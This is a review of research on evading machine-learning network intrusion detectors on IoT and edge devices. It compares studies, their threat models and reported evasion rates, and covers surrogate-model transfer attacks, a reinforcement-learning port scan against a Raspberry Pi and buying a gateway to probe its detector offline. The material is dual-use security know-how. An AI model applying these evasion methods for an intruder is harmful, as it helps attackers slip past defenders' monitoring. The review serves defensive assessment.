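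Network features also differ from pixels in that some are binary or categorical. As elShehaby and Matrawy note, a flag is either 0 or 1, so a flag already at 1 cannot be increased. A protocol number can't take an arbitrary value either, since some numbers are unassigned. Such features leave gradient methods little room for the small adjustments they depend on.

An altered flow that could exist on a network may still be useless to the attacker. Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, separate two requirements. Validity means that the example obeys the structure of network data, and coherence means that it still behaves like the attack it came from. They illustrate both with a slow denial-of-service attack that holds connections open on a web server, which closes any connection after 30 seconds of inactivity. A flow whose shortest gap between packets is 26 seconds and whose longest is 24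 is invalid, because the shortest gap cannot exceed the longest. A flow with a gap of 32 seconds is valid but incoherent. A detector might well call it benign, and would be correct, because the server closes the connection before the next packet arrives.

Because of these constraints, feature-space results are better evidence that a model is robust than that it can be attacked with real traffic. A model that withstood every feature edit up to a certain size would also withstand every change of traffic that moved the features no further than that. But a successful edit proves little, because there may be no traffic that produces the edited features. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, 2026) therefore reports such results as a weakness of the model, not as proof that an attacker could generate the traffic.

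Feature-space tests can understate the risk as well as exaggerate it if they try only small edits. Researchers took the practice of testing small changes from image recognition, where a person might notice a large one. Nobody looks at network flows that way, and an attacker may be content to take twice as long. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* converts its edit sizes into changes in the original features. An edit of 0.05 on its scale raises the median changeable feature by about 18%, an edit of 0.2 nearly doubles it, and an edit of 0.5 multiplies it by five. The paper treats changes up to 0.2 as realistic and uses 0.5 as a stress test. A model that withstands only tiny edits may therefore still fail against a patient attacker.

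### Han and colleagues' traffic-space attack

Han and colleagues described their attack as the first practical one to change traffic without full knowledge of the detector. Their attacker knows nothing about the classifier and never sees its output. The attacker can alter only traffic from devices it controls, and can add only limited delay and a limited number of extra packets. The attack uses a surrogate model to choose feature values that a detector would probably accept, then searches for permitted changes that bring the traffic's features close to those values.

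The main target was Kitsune, an anomaly detector made of many small neural networks. The researchers tested it on six recordings of hostile traffic, each with 10,000 to 20,000 packets in total. They varied what the attacker knew about Kitsune's features and measured the share of previously detected hostile packets that it no longer flagged.

| Hostile traffic | Evasion with all features known | Evasion with no features known |
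|---|---|---|
| Botnet scanning for devices | 99.4% | 83.5% |
| Fuzzing (sending malformed input to find flaws) | 98.7% | 82.7% |
| Port scan | 97.7% | 35.6% |
| Flood using a device-discovery protocol | 78.5% | 53.2% |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| DDoS flood | 55.9% | 33.1% |

An attacker who knew none of the detector's features guessed them from the ones detectors commonly use. These guesses were enough to hide most of the botnet's packets, but not knowing the features cut the port scan's evasion rate by more than half.

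An attack can evade detection for most of its packets and still be noticed. By the paper's figures, Kitsune originally flagged about 7,400 hostile packets in the botnet recording. When the attacker knew none of the features, roughly 1,200 of those packets still triggered it, and an operator would hardly overlook that many. When the attacker knew all the features, only about 40 did. Kitsune also flagged around 150 benign packets in the same recording, so an operator could easily have missed those 40 among the false alarms.

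The DDoS result shows that an attack is harder to disguise when it starts far from the decision boundary. The flood's anomaly score fell by more than 99.99% on average, but Kitsune still flagged almost half of the packets because they started many orders of magnitude further from normal traffic than those in the other attacks.

Han and colleagues also tried five other kinds of model and a second set of features, based on whole flows. Evasion rates ranged from 18% to 99% across these combinations. An isolation forest, which singles out records that are easy to separate from the rest, was the hardest to fool overall, but testing it only with a white-box attack would have understated its vulnerability. On the botnet traffic, an earlier traffic-changing attack with full access to the model evaded the forest 0.5% of the time, while the new attack, with no access to the model, evaded it 34% of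 the time.

The researchers replayed the original and altered traffic against virtual machines to check that the altered version still did harm. The outcome was the same in all six cases, although the floods lost some bandwidth because their packets were further apart. The botnet, for instance, still found the same eight open devices. This check is the most valuable part of the study because much earlier work had skipped it.

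However, the attack ran offline. The researchers altered complete recordings and played them back, so they always knew what came next, whereas an intruder in a live exchange must send each packet before seeing the reply. Traffic from other machines could also disturb features that combine several senders, and the method does not work on detectors that read message contents. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes later work by Tan and colleagues that addresses the timing problem by predicting how a flow will develop while the attacker is still sending it. The paper reports that this approach had an evasion rate of at least 64.2% on most of the classifiers tested, and notes that attacks that avoid querying the target need training data representative of the victim's network.

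A review by Vitorino and colleagues helps show how unusual the work of Han and colleagues was. The reviewers searched four publishers' libraries in 2023 and found 936 records on adversarial learning and intrusion detection. They excluded 703 that reused existing methods without relevant changes, and after following up references they reviewed 98 publications. Their table of the most relevant evasion methods has 26 entries, of which they mark only five as potentially able to respect a network's constraints. Two of the five come from image recognition and qualify because they alter very few features. The other three were designed for intrusion detection and require the attacker to know the detector's features.

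### The sceptical case

elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed papers published from 2022 onwards to see whether attacks had become more realistic since then. They drew an attack tree, a diagram that starts from the attacker's goal and branches into everything the attacker would need to reach it, and marked the requirements that an outsider would struggle to meet. Their paper, a draft circulated in March 2026 for comment, does not claim that evasion is impossible. It claims that the gap between research and practice is wide.

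Their argument starts from the feature vector, the list of numbers that $F$ passes to $M$. Outsiders can't access this vector, so the whole feature-space branch of the tree, which contains most of the research, does not describe real attacks. Few researchers on the other side dispute this.

Outsiders also rarely know which features the detector uses or how it preprocesses them. In image recognition the attacker knows that the input is pixels, but every designer of an intrusion detector chooses different measurements. elShehaby and Matrawy object to studies that call an attack black-box but give the attacker the feature list. They are right about the term, but not knowing the features hinders attackers less in practice than they suggest. Han and colleagues note that designers often publish their features, and their own attack hid between a third and five-sixths of the hostile packets from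 the Kitsune detector without knowledge of its features.

The model itself is harder to learn about. An organisation that builds its own detector has no reason to publish the architecture or the weights. One that buys a detector may configure it differently from other customers, so even an attacker who knows the product doesn't know exactly how a particular installation is set up.

An attacker could make up for not knowing the model by querying it, but a network detector sends its alerts to security staff, not to the sender of the traffic. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) also criticises black-box studies that give the attacker unrestricted access to the detector's answers. Some threat models avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker has taken over the detection system. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that such an attacker could use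 trial and error to find traffic that evades detection, without needing gradients, and they don't regard this as a machine-learning problem at all.

This is probably the strongest of their premises for a passive sensor like the one on the Siemens gateway. It is weaker for a gateway that acts on its own detections, because a sender whose connection suddenly stops working has some evidence of being detected. That evidence is weak, since connections fail for many reasons. Vitorino and colleagues note that an attacker may not learn that an example evaded detection until the entire attack succeeds. But they also expect the growth of wireless and IoT traffic to give attackers many more opportunities to query a detector.

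The last obstacle is keeping the attack working. Altering a header can make the receiving machine discard the packet, and altering the content can remove whatever made it harmful. Han and colleagues checked for this in their replay tests, published in 2021, and elShehaby and Matrawy list three attacks that preserve the malicious function. elShehaby and Matrawy's claim, citing a 2023 survey, that existing problem-space studies do not check whether the altered traffic still works is therefore too broad.

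### Three partly feasible routes

Those three attacks correspond to three routes that elShehaby and Matrawy consider partly feasible.

An attacker can alter the traffic blindly, at random or by rule of thumb, with no knowledge of the detector. They could do this from an infected machine inside an organisation without much skill. But with no feedback, the attacker can't tell whether the changes help. Some have no measurable effect on detection, and others make the traffic easier to catch. Han and colleagues also found uneven results when they tested random changes for comparison. Spreading packets out in time hid 63% of the botnet's packets from Kitsune but only 14% of the DDoS flood's, and duplicating some of the traffic did almost nothing to hide the botnet's traffic.

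An attacker can also try to infer the detector's behaviour from signs of how busy the system is, but these signs vary with network load and hardware, and watching them for long increases the risk of discovery.

Finally, an attacker can train a surrogate on traffic like the target's and rely on transferability. Debicha and colleagues' 2023 attack on botnet detectors, the example elShehaby and Matrawy chose, needs no queries and changes only quantities that the sender controls. But by elShehaby and Matrawy's reading, it assumes that the attacker holds half of the target's training data. Someone who has infected a few machines can record the traffic passing through them, but would not get a large labelled dataset that way. The surrogate may also differ from the real detector in ways that make the attack fail.

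### Old knowledge against a retrained model

Attackers who learn something about a detector may find that the operator has since updated it. elShehaby and Matrawy tested this with three detectors trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the simulated company network. The detectors were an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers, a convolutional network and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates benign from hostile records with a flat boundary.

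The attacker had complete knowledge of each model and used three gradient-based methods to edit the test records. The detectors were then retrained on a random sample of the data from all the days so far, as an operator might do every night, and the attacker used gradients from the old models to attack the updated ones. The training data contained no manipulated examples. The ranges below cover the three attack methods.

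| Detector | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy, current knowledge | Accuracy, after one daily update | Detection rate, current knowledge | Detection rate, after one daily update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.7% | 75.0–75.6% | 93.8–94.6% | 50.1–51.3% | 88.0–89.6% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 58.4–84.2% | 93.0–95.7% | 92.0–99.5% | 96.9–99.9% |
| SVM | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 0% | 100% |

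Every detector was back above 90% accuracy after one update. But the ordinary neural network's detection rate, which matters more, did not fully recover. The network had detected virtually every attack before the manipulation, and after the update it still missed more than one in ten. A second update did not help consistently, and under two of the three methods the network's detection rate fell to about 86%.

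The convolutional network, by contrast, lost accuracy mostly through false alarms, and it still caught at least 92% of the hostile records under the freshest attack. The researchers had edited the entire test set, including the benign records, but a real intruder would have no reason to disguise other people's harmless traffic and usually no means of doing so. In practice, the detector would therefore have lost far fewer detections than the drop in accuracy implies.

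The SVM, the strangest case, went from missing everything to matching its pre-attack figures to three decimal places, under all three methods and on both days. elShehaby and Matrawy explain the recoveries generally by saying that retraining shifts a model's weights, so old edits no longer point in a damaging direction. That is plausible, but so complete a recovery is surprising given how often manipulated inputs transfer between similar models. The result is worth repeating on other data before anyone relies on it.

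The experiment used only feature-space attacks and three days of data from a dataset recorded in 2018, whose feature and labelling errors the authors acknowledge. They deliberately tested the simplest retraining against an attacker with perfect knowledge, reasoning that if it weakens that attacker, it should weaken a more limited one too. This doesn't follow for attackers who make blind changes, because those changes don't depend on the model's gradients, and the authors expect retraining to make little difference to them. Retraining therefore works best against the sophisticated attacks that the authors consider least likely.

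Daily retraining also requires fresh data with reliable labels, which the researchers' dataset already included. A small gateway may lack both the labels and the computing power to retrain. If its detector runs unchanged for a year, an attacker's knowledge of it will stay accurate for that whole time.

### What real attackers do

The sceptics often cite *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), written by academic researchers and staff from Meta, Norton and the AI-security company Robust Intelligence. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

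They then carried out the study of phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues cite. The detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022, and two researchers looked through them until they reached a planned limit of 100 suspicious pages. The study's 100 adversarial examples are therefore only candidates and not a full count. The most common trick, used on 25 of the pages, was to change the style of the company's name. Phishers had been using some of the other methods, such as blurring and cropping, against text-recognition software for decades.

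Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) wrote that they could not be certain how the phishers had made the pages, since an image produced with gradients can look like one produced by an educated guess. When they presented the work at a conference, their final answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The sample is also weak because it contained only pages about which the detector was uncertain. It would have missed the most successful adversarial examples, which a detector confidently accepts. The finding also concerns pictures of web pages. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the finding as showing no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade intrusion detection. The citation is accurate about the missing evidence, but Apruzzese and colleagues had not examined the logs of a network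 intrusion detector.

Their economic argument carries over better. Attackers want results for the least money and effort, and Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos asking why defenders should prioritise adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already get past detectors. They also analysed a 2021 contest to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors. Contestants could submit as many pages as they liked and saw a score each time, which is far more feedback than a network intruder receives. Four teams got a perfect result, but the winners, two researchers from the security company Kaspersky, finished on the last of the 42 days, and the third-placed contestant needed 12 days. The winners used only 320 queries, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the labour involved.

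Large commercial systems are even harder to attack. Facebook's defence against spam had four layers, which looked for automation, suspicious accounts, unusual activity and prohibited content. A blocked spammer could not tell which layer had blocked them. An edge gateway with one small model and a few rules offers much less of this protection.

### Cheap guesses and purchased devices

Attackers may not need to compute gradients, so the fact that they don't is only moderately reassuring. The phishers' crops and blurs had at least reduced a commercial detector's confidence. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Barracuda identified more than a million phishing emails containing hidden harmless text, which the senders had inserted to get past conventional and AI-based filters. The attackers had used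 language models to scale up the campaigns. An email's sender writes the entire message, so the case does not show how often a similar guess would succeed on network traffic. It does show that a crude method can be worthwhile for an attacker if it is easy to repeat, and that language models can make repeating it easier.

Edge devices also weaken the sceptics' assumptions about what an attacker can know. Apruzzese and colleagues describe network detectors as "invisible" to ordinary users, who can't tell whether the system reacted, when, or why. Only privileged users such as administrators can configure it and read its output. But anyone who buys a gateway becomes its administrator. An intruder could buy one and query its detector in private, as often as the hardware allows. If the manufacturer ships the same detection model to every customer, what the intruder learned would apply to the other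 gateways too. It is also doubtful that a model stored on a customer's device would stay secret. A 2021 survey of phone apps cited in the same paper found that 41% of those using machine learning did not protect their models at all.

This argument applies best to a pre-trained classifier that every unit shares. A detector that learns each site's normal traffic will have different decision boundaries at each one, and an operator may have changed the threshold. The purchased copy is then only a surrogate, though a much better one than an outsider could build from published papers. It would also reveal the features, and knowing those made a large difference to the port scan in Han and colleagues' tests. Buying the device doesn't remove the limits on traffic. The attacker still can't control the victim's replies, and a flood must still send enough traffic to overwhelm its target.

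### Documented cases

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a real intruder using adversarial machine learning to evade a network intrusion detector. The closest recorded examples are tests by the manufacturer Palo Alto Networks. In one, recorded in AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the company's researchers evaded a deep-learning detector for the traffic that malware exchanges with its controllers. They worked with a model trained on data similar to the production system's, which an outsider would have had trouble obtaining. In another, the company's researchers bypassed a detector of the domain names that botnets generate. PromptRiskDB labels both cases "Exercise" (*Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic*; *Botnet Domain Generation Algorithm (DGA) Detection Evasion*). It labels a third case, *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection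 System*, "Incident", but the target was a detector of phishing pages.

All of these entries come from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that researchers often consult for real-world examples. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed many of its cases and found recurring problems with calling them real-world attacks. In some, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal.

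The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that attacks are absent for network detectors than for email or phishing filters. A phishing message that gets through reaches a person, who may report it. A hostile flow that a detector scores as benign produces no alert, and investigators who later discover the intrusion by other means may have no reason to ask why the model missed it. Even if they did ask, they would need the original traffic and the model version running at the time to tell a deliberate disguise from an ordinary false negative.

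## Evasion measured on IoT and edge detectors

Researchers have no documented intrusion to study, so they have to measure evasion in experiments, most of which edit stored records. The experiment closest to a working edge deployment sent real probes to a running detector. In *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion*, North, Kaluskar and colleagues (2026) installed three learned detectors on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a cheap computer, and let a program practise port scans against them. A port scan sends probes to many numbered ports on a machine to find out which services it offers. The scan does no damage itself, but intruders often use one to choose their next step.

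### An adaptive port scan against a Raspberry Pi

North and colleagues trained three detectors on TON_IoT. The first was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees. The others were a convolutional network and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network, here with four hidden layers. Software on the Pi converted live traffic into 154 features, including counts of connections and failures over the past 3 to 60 seconds, so each probe affected how the detector scored the next.

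The attacker was a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. For each probe, it chose one of 1,250 combinations of timing, header flags and payload size. It earned up to one point, reduced for slowness, if the detector classified the probe as normal, and lost one point if the detector classified it as scanning. Each run lasted 10,000 probes, and the evasion rate is the share of the last 1,000 that the detector classified as normal.

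The researchers also varied how many of the detector's features the learner had access to, and called the three settings black-box, gray-box and white-box. The black-box learner had access to no features but still received the detector's verdict on every probe. Even the white-box learner had no access to the model's parameters, although NIST's definition of white-box would include them. The evasion rates below are averages of three runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

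| Detector | Ordinary scan detected | Evasion, no features visible | Evasion, 20 features visible | Evasion, all 154 visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 99.8% | 92.9 ± 2.8% | 61.9 ± 19.0% | 76.9 ± 2.3% |
| Convolutional network | 98.0% | 84.3 ± 12.3% | 84.9 ± 3.9% | 98.1 ± 0.4% |
| MLP | 91.1% | 97.6 ± 1.8% | 96.3 ± 0.5% | 98.3 ± 1.8% |

All three detectors did well against an ordinary scan of 1,000 ports and badly against the learner. But the learner did worse against XGBoost when it had access to some or all of the features than when it had access to none. In principle, an attacker can ignore extra information, so the drop reflects a weakness in this particular learner.

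A learner that receives no features gets the same blank input every time, so it only has to find one combination that works and repeat it. With features, it has to learn which combination suits each situation from the same 10,000 probes, and those probes keep changing the time-window features in its input. North and colleagues suggest that these changes may cause the instability, but their experiments do not isolate a cause. They also tried a version of the algorithm that corrects a known tendency to overrate some actions, and it was no more stable.

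The average evasion rate of 61.9% against XGBoost comes from three runs that reached 37.8%, 63.7% and 84.2%. An attacker who could run the learner several times would keep the best result, so the average is a better measure of the learner's reliability than of XGBoost's resistance. A much simpler learner, which kept a running score for each combination and ignored the features, evaded XGBoost 97.4% of the time, the convolutional network 99.8% and the MLP 98.1%. The researchers ran it only once per detector, but the results suggest that hiding the features would not have protected any of them.

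It is less clear how much of the evasion was due to learning. In two of the three runs without visible features, the main learner sent exactly the same sequence of probes to all three detectors even though their verdicts differed, so the verdicts can't have influenced its choices much. The MLP also classified the first probe as normal in about 96% to 98% of episodes (blocks of 20 probes), and that count seems to include the early episodes, when the learner was still choosing mostly at random. The MLP may be bad at recognising any probe that doesn't resemble a standard scan. A plain scan sent at the learner's pace would have been a useful comparison.

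### What the learner was given

The learner's main advantage was receiving the detector's verdict after every probe. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that an outsider rarely gets this feedback. North and colleagues explicitly assume it is available, an assumption they present as best suited to prolonged reconnaissance or practice against a similar deployment. An attacker who bought a copy of the gateway could practise in private, but practising on the victim's network would set off an alert for every probe the detector caught.

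The detector also stayed fixed while the learner had 10,000 chances to improve. The study did not test retraining or a change of threshold, so its results don't show how long a learned strategy would keep working. Assuming a fixed detector is more realistic for a rarely updated gateway than for a detector that staff retrain every night.

The third caveat is that some probes gave the scanner no information. The researchers examined the replies to 32,500 probes from later runs. One of the five probe types, which accounted for 5,940 of these probes, drew the same reply from every port, open or closed. The learner was still rewarded for using it. This type made up 73% of the learner's choices in one run against XGBoost with 20 features visible, and 72% in one run against the convolutional network with every feature visible. Much of the 98.1% evasion rate against that network may therefore represent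 scanning that discovered nothing.

The other four types drew different replies from open and closed ports, and about 96% of the probes sent without visible features were of these types. The 92.9% rate against XGBoost is therefore better evidence of a working scan than the 98.1% rate against the convolutional network. This evidence still rests mostly on the experiment's own logs of port states, and the researchers found one case where those logs were wrong.

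### Transfer between the three detectors

The researchers then froze five of the trained learners and tested each with 500 probes against a detector it had not trained against. Three that had trained against XGBoost evaded the convolutional network 99.8%, 99.8% and 96.8% of the time. A learner trained against the convolutional network evaded XGBoost 65.0% of the time, and one trained against the MLP did so 0.4% of the time, or in two of 500 probes.

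North and colleagues do not explain this spread, but their test procedure makes extreme results likely. A frozen learner always takes the same action in the same situation, so one bad action can fail hundreds of times in a row. The target probably mattered too, since the convolutional network classified several types of probe as normal, while XGBoost's classifications depended more on the type.

The learners that could see 20 features faced a further problem, because each detector had its own list of the 20 most important features. The lists for XGBoost and the convolutional network shared only six. Yet the learner that moved from XGBoost to the convolutional network still evaded it 99.8% of the time, so mismatched lists can't be the whole explanation. With only five pairings, each from a single run, an average transfer rate would mean very little.

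### Black-box evasion on stored IoT traffic

In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who never queries the detector. Their targets were a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and k-nearest neighbours, which labels a record according to the most similar training examples. They excluded neural networks, arguing that simpler models suit IoT hardware and have received less study. The data came from TON_IoT and BoT-IoT.

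The attacker trains a surrogate model on separate data, uses it to find changes that should make malicious traffic pass as benign, and relies on those changes also fooling the target detector (transferability). The attacker changes only quantities that a sender controls and others that depend on them. Before the attack, all four detectors scored above 90% on precision, recall and F1. Afterwards, detection rates averaged across four kinds of surrogate were 49% for nearest neighbours, 52% for the decision tree, 53% for the random forest and 64% for XGBoost.

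Detection fell by very different amounts for different types of attack, which averages don't show. XGBoost's detection of DDoS flows fell from 100% to 14% on BoT-IoT, but from 96% to 38% on TON_IoT. Every detector's detection rate for traffic labelled "backdoor" (here, malware that gives an intruder remote access, not a poisoned model) fell from above 90% to below 10%.

The surrogate did not have to be the same type of model as the target. Flows altered using a random forest surrogate reduced detection the most for all four targets. They lowered XGBoost's detection rate to 53%, compared with 63% when the surrogate was also an XGBoost model. Attacks transferred much more evenly between models here than in the Raspberry Pi study, probably because of where the attacker's data came from.

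In the threat model, an outsider builds a replica of the victim's network and records its traffic. In the experiment, however, Debicha and colleagues split each dataset in half and gave one half to the attacker. The attacker's and defender's models differed by at most about one percentage point in their scores on unmodified traffic. The results therefore apply to an attacker who has already done the hardest part of the attack, building a nearly perfect replica. elShehaby and Matrawy raised the same objection to the 2023 botnet attack by Debicha and colleagues.

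The study also altered flow records without replaying them as traffic. Its software kept the values within permitted ranges and consistent with one another, but this doesn't establish that the attack still worked. The paper describes average changes in duration of around a second as subtle, but whether they are depends on the flow. If a flow lasted a tenth of a second, an extra second would cut its packet rate to one eleventh, and a flood at that rate might no longer overwhelm its target.

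### One dataset, three models and 11 types of attack

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* examines which kinds of model and attack are the most fragile. It uses ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of about 1.2 million flows that covers benign traffic and 11 types of attack. The paper compares a random forest with two neural networks, labeled a CNN (convolutional neural network) and an LSTM. An LSTM is a recurrent network meant for sequences, but this one receives each flow as a sequence of length one. The "CNN" consists of six fully connected layers with no convolutions, so its results are not evidence about convolutional detectors.

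The attacker edits the model's input features using either one gradient step or 40 smaller ones. Edit sizes are in standard deviations of each feature, so 0.01 means 1% of a standard deviation.

| Test | "CNN" accuracy | LSTM accuracy | Random forest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| One step, edit of 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| 40 steps, edit of 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
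| One step, edit of 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| 40 steps, edit of 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The paper calls the forest a "false champion" because it had the best accuracy on clean data but collapsed at the smallest edit size. It recommends the "CNN" for practical use, although it led only at that smallest size, and the LSTM was slightly ahead at both larger ones.

The forest probably missed almost every altered attack by labelling it benign. At the smallest edit, its accuracy was 26.8% and its weighted F1 was 0.116. Benign records make up 26.9% of the test set, so a detector that labelled everything benign would score almost the same, with 26.9% accuracy and a weighted F1 of about 0.114.

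This does not show that forests are fragile in general. The models' inputs included a flow identifier, port numbers and a timestamp, the kind of columns that Alemayehu and colleagues removed before training. In a recording spread evenly over five days, an edit of 0.01 would shift the timestamp by about 21 minutes, which could move a record from one session to another. A forest that had learned when each attack took place would score almost perfectly on clean data and fail once the times shifted. This would explain both results, but the paper did not test it. A real sender cannot change the gateway's clock or the identifier it assigns.

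The paper's comparison of attack types also needs care. It reports that F1 fell by up to 78% for reconnaissance, such as port scans and ping sweeps, but by only 0.04% for password guessing. It supports this ranking with what it calls a CLEVER score, which normally means an estimate of the smallest edit that would fool a given model. The paper's formula instead gives the average distance between records of the same class. This calculation doesn't involve a model, so it can't measure a model's robustness. Two of the 11 attack types were also too rare to judge, with 142 test records for one and one for the other.

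The authors concede that their edited inputs "will still result in broken network packet samples", so the results measure the models' sensitivity but don't demonstrate a working attack.

### Detectors on a drone

In *Impact of Query and Non-Query Black-Box Evasion Attacks on UAV Intrusion Detection*, Aboelmagd, Mishra and colleagues used recordings from a small drone, the DJI Tello, which flew planned routes while one computer controlled it and another monitored its wireless traffic. Each record had an unusual mix of inputs for an edge device: 31 physical features, such as position and speed, and 34 network features, such as frame length and signal quality. The detectors had to recognise false data injection, in which an attacker falsifies the drone's position estimates to push it off course.

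The study compares two ways of evading the detector without knowing its parameters. The transfer attacks use a surrogate model trained on a separate public dataset recorded on a similar drone, and the query attacks use the outputs of the operator's own detector. The table gives detection rates for two attacks of each kind.

| Detector | Unaltered attack | Transfer, fast gradient | Transfer, optimised | Query, labels only | Query, with scores |
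|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.4% | 8.5% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| Linear SVM | 95.9% | 68.3% | 36.2% | 40.5% | 36.1% |
| Ordinary neural network | 99.4% | 76.7% | 80.8% | 89.8% | 47.5% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 54.2% | 73.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| LSTM | 99.6% | 68.6% | 34.8% | 39.3% | 32.0% |

Using a different dataset for the surrogate is a fairer test of a black-box attacker than splitting one dataset in half. Aboelmagd and colleagues conclude that query attacks consistently do more damage than transfer attacks. Their results support this for the query attack that received the detector's scores, except against the random forest, which fell to about 9% under all four attacks. But the ordinary neural network detected more of the label-only query attack than of either transfer attack, so an attacker who sees only alerts may gain little from querying some detectors.

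The exact rates may not be reliable. The attacker could change any feature by up to half a standard deviation, including readings from the drone's own sensors. The equations also perturb a benign record, so it is unclear whether an "evasive" record describes a drone under attack. The convolutional network's false-alarm rate ranged from 0.2% to 39.5% across the tests. Altering only malicious records can't change how often a fixed detector flags benign ones, so something else must have changed between tests.

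### Trees against neural networks

Both studies that compared a random forest with neural networks found the forest much easier to fool, but neither supports a general ranking. The drone study's forest had only five trees, each at most two levels deep, whereas the forests in the ACI-IoT-2023 study had at least 100 trees. The ACI-IoT-2023 study attacked its neural networks directly but tested the forest on inputs made to fool the "CNN". Transferred attacks are usually weaker, which makes the forest's collapse more striking, but the result can't be separated from the effect of the identifier and timestamp columns.

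The Raspberry Pi study offers the fairest comparison because all three detectors had the same training data, features, hardware and attacker. XGBoost was harder to evade than either neural network when the learner could see features. Without visible features, the evasion rate against XGBoost fell between the rates against the two networks, and the simple learner evaded all three detectors more than 97% of the time. XGBoost also did best of the four models that Debicha and colleagues tested, but the other three were not neural networks. An operator choosing between trees and neural networks would learn more from testing the candidate models than from these rankings.

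### Comparing success rates

A figure such as "90% evasion" can mean different things depending on what a study counts and what it lets the attacker change.

| Study | What the main figure counts | Out of | What the attacker could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North and colleagues | Probes called normal | The last 1,000 probes of each run | Real probes |
| Debicha and colleagues | Altered flows still detected | Altered attack flows | Quantities a sender controls, in stored records |
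| *Categorical Robustness Assessment* | Records given exactly the right label | All test records, including benign ones | All 30 input numbers |
| Aboelmagd and colleagues | Altered records still detected | Apparently, altered records only | All features, including sensor readings |

A single result can be reported as several different figures. When XGBoost's detection rate for DDoS flows on TON_IoT fell from 96% to 38%, XGBoost missed 62% of the altered flows. The rate fell by 58 percentage points, or 60% of its original value. These figures are close because the detector started near 100%. If a weaker detector fell from 60% to 30%, it would miss 70% of attacks, but the attacker would have hidden only half of those it used to catch.

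Han and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only packets that the detector had flagged before the attack. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) does the same for detectors that analyse networks of connections, so existing misses do not count as successes for the attacker. It also recommends reporting success at several levels of attacker effort, along with the smallest effort that achieves complete evasion. If an attack cannot be applied to a design, the paper recommends reporting that rather than treating it as robustness.

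It is unclear which malicious records the drone study counted in its detection rates. The paper describes a test set in which half the malicious records were ordinary attacks and half were altered ones. The forest detected 94.4% of ordinary attacks, so its overall detection rate on that set would be at least about 47%, even if it missed every altered attack. The reported rates of around 9% must therefore leave out the ordinary attacks. With them included, the forest would have detected roughly half of the malicious records.

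The unit of an evasion rate matters as much as its denominator, and none of these rates is the probability that an intruder gets in unnoticed. At a 92.9% evasion rate per probe, the detector would still label about 71 probes in a 1,000-port scan as something other than normal. If each probe had the same independent chance of escaping, a scan of 20 ports would pass without an alert only 23% of the time. At 98.3% per probe, the chance would be 71%. Real probes are not independent, since the detector's features cover up to a minute of traffic, but the calculation shows how a detector that misses most probes might still catch most scans.

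### Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, Zigbee and LoRa

Few studies of edge detectors test evasion. *Intelligent defense at the edge*, a survey of intrusion detection for the IoT, finds that researchers have mostly tested their models against conventional attacks. *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things* finds that few studies of industrial detectors assess robustness rigorously. There is even less evidence for detectors that examine short-range wireless protocols. The experiments on TON_IoT, BoT-IoT and ACI-IoT-2023 use flow records, which omit most of what is specific to a wireless link.

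Researchers have good Wi-Fi data but have mostly used it for purposes other than measuring evasion. *Knowledge-to-Data* (Kampourakis et al., 2026) describes the AWID family of datasets as a widely adopted reference benchmark. Ahmad and colleagues compare earlier AWID3 detectors by accuracy and F1. One, an ensemble that used only Wi-Fi header features to detect application-layer attacks, reached an accuracy of 98.73% but an F1 of 88.07%.

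The drone study comes closest to a measured evasion test on Wi-Fi, since its network features include frame lengths and signal quality. But it mixes them with flight data and lets the attacker edit both, so how much the wireless features contributed to the results is unknown. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) evaluates the robustness of models that use Wi-Fi signals as a sensor, for example to recognise movement in a room. These models read the same radio channel as a Wi-Fi intrusion detector but perform a different task.

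Bluetooth has learned detectors and public data, but published evasion tests are hard to find, and the same is true of Zigbee, a low-power protocol common in smart homes. Cai and Fang built a physical Bluetooth testbed, collected more than 1.3 million packets and reported 99.02% accuracy in detecting spoofing, with a false-alarm rate of 2.04%. *Secure Bluetooth Communication in Smart Healthcare Systems* offers a dataset and a detector for medical settings, where vulnerable devices include insulin pumps and pacemakers. Both studies cover ordinary attacks rather than evasion. In the Raspberry Pi study, high accuracy against ordinary attacks did not protect against evasion, but there are no measurements of whether Bluetooth detectors would fail in the same way.

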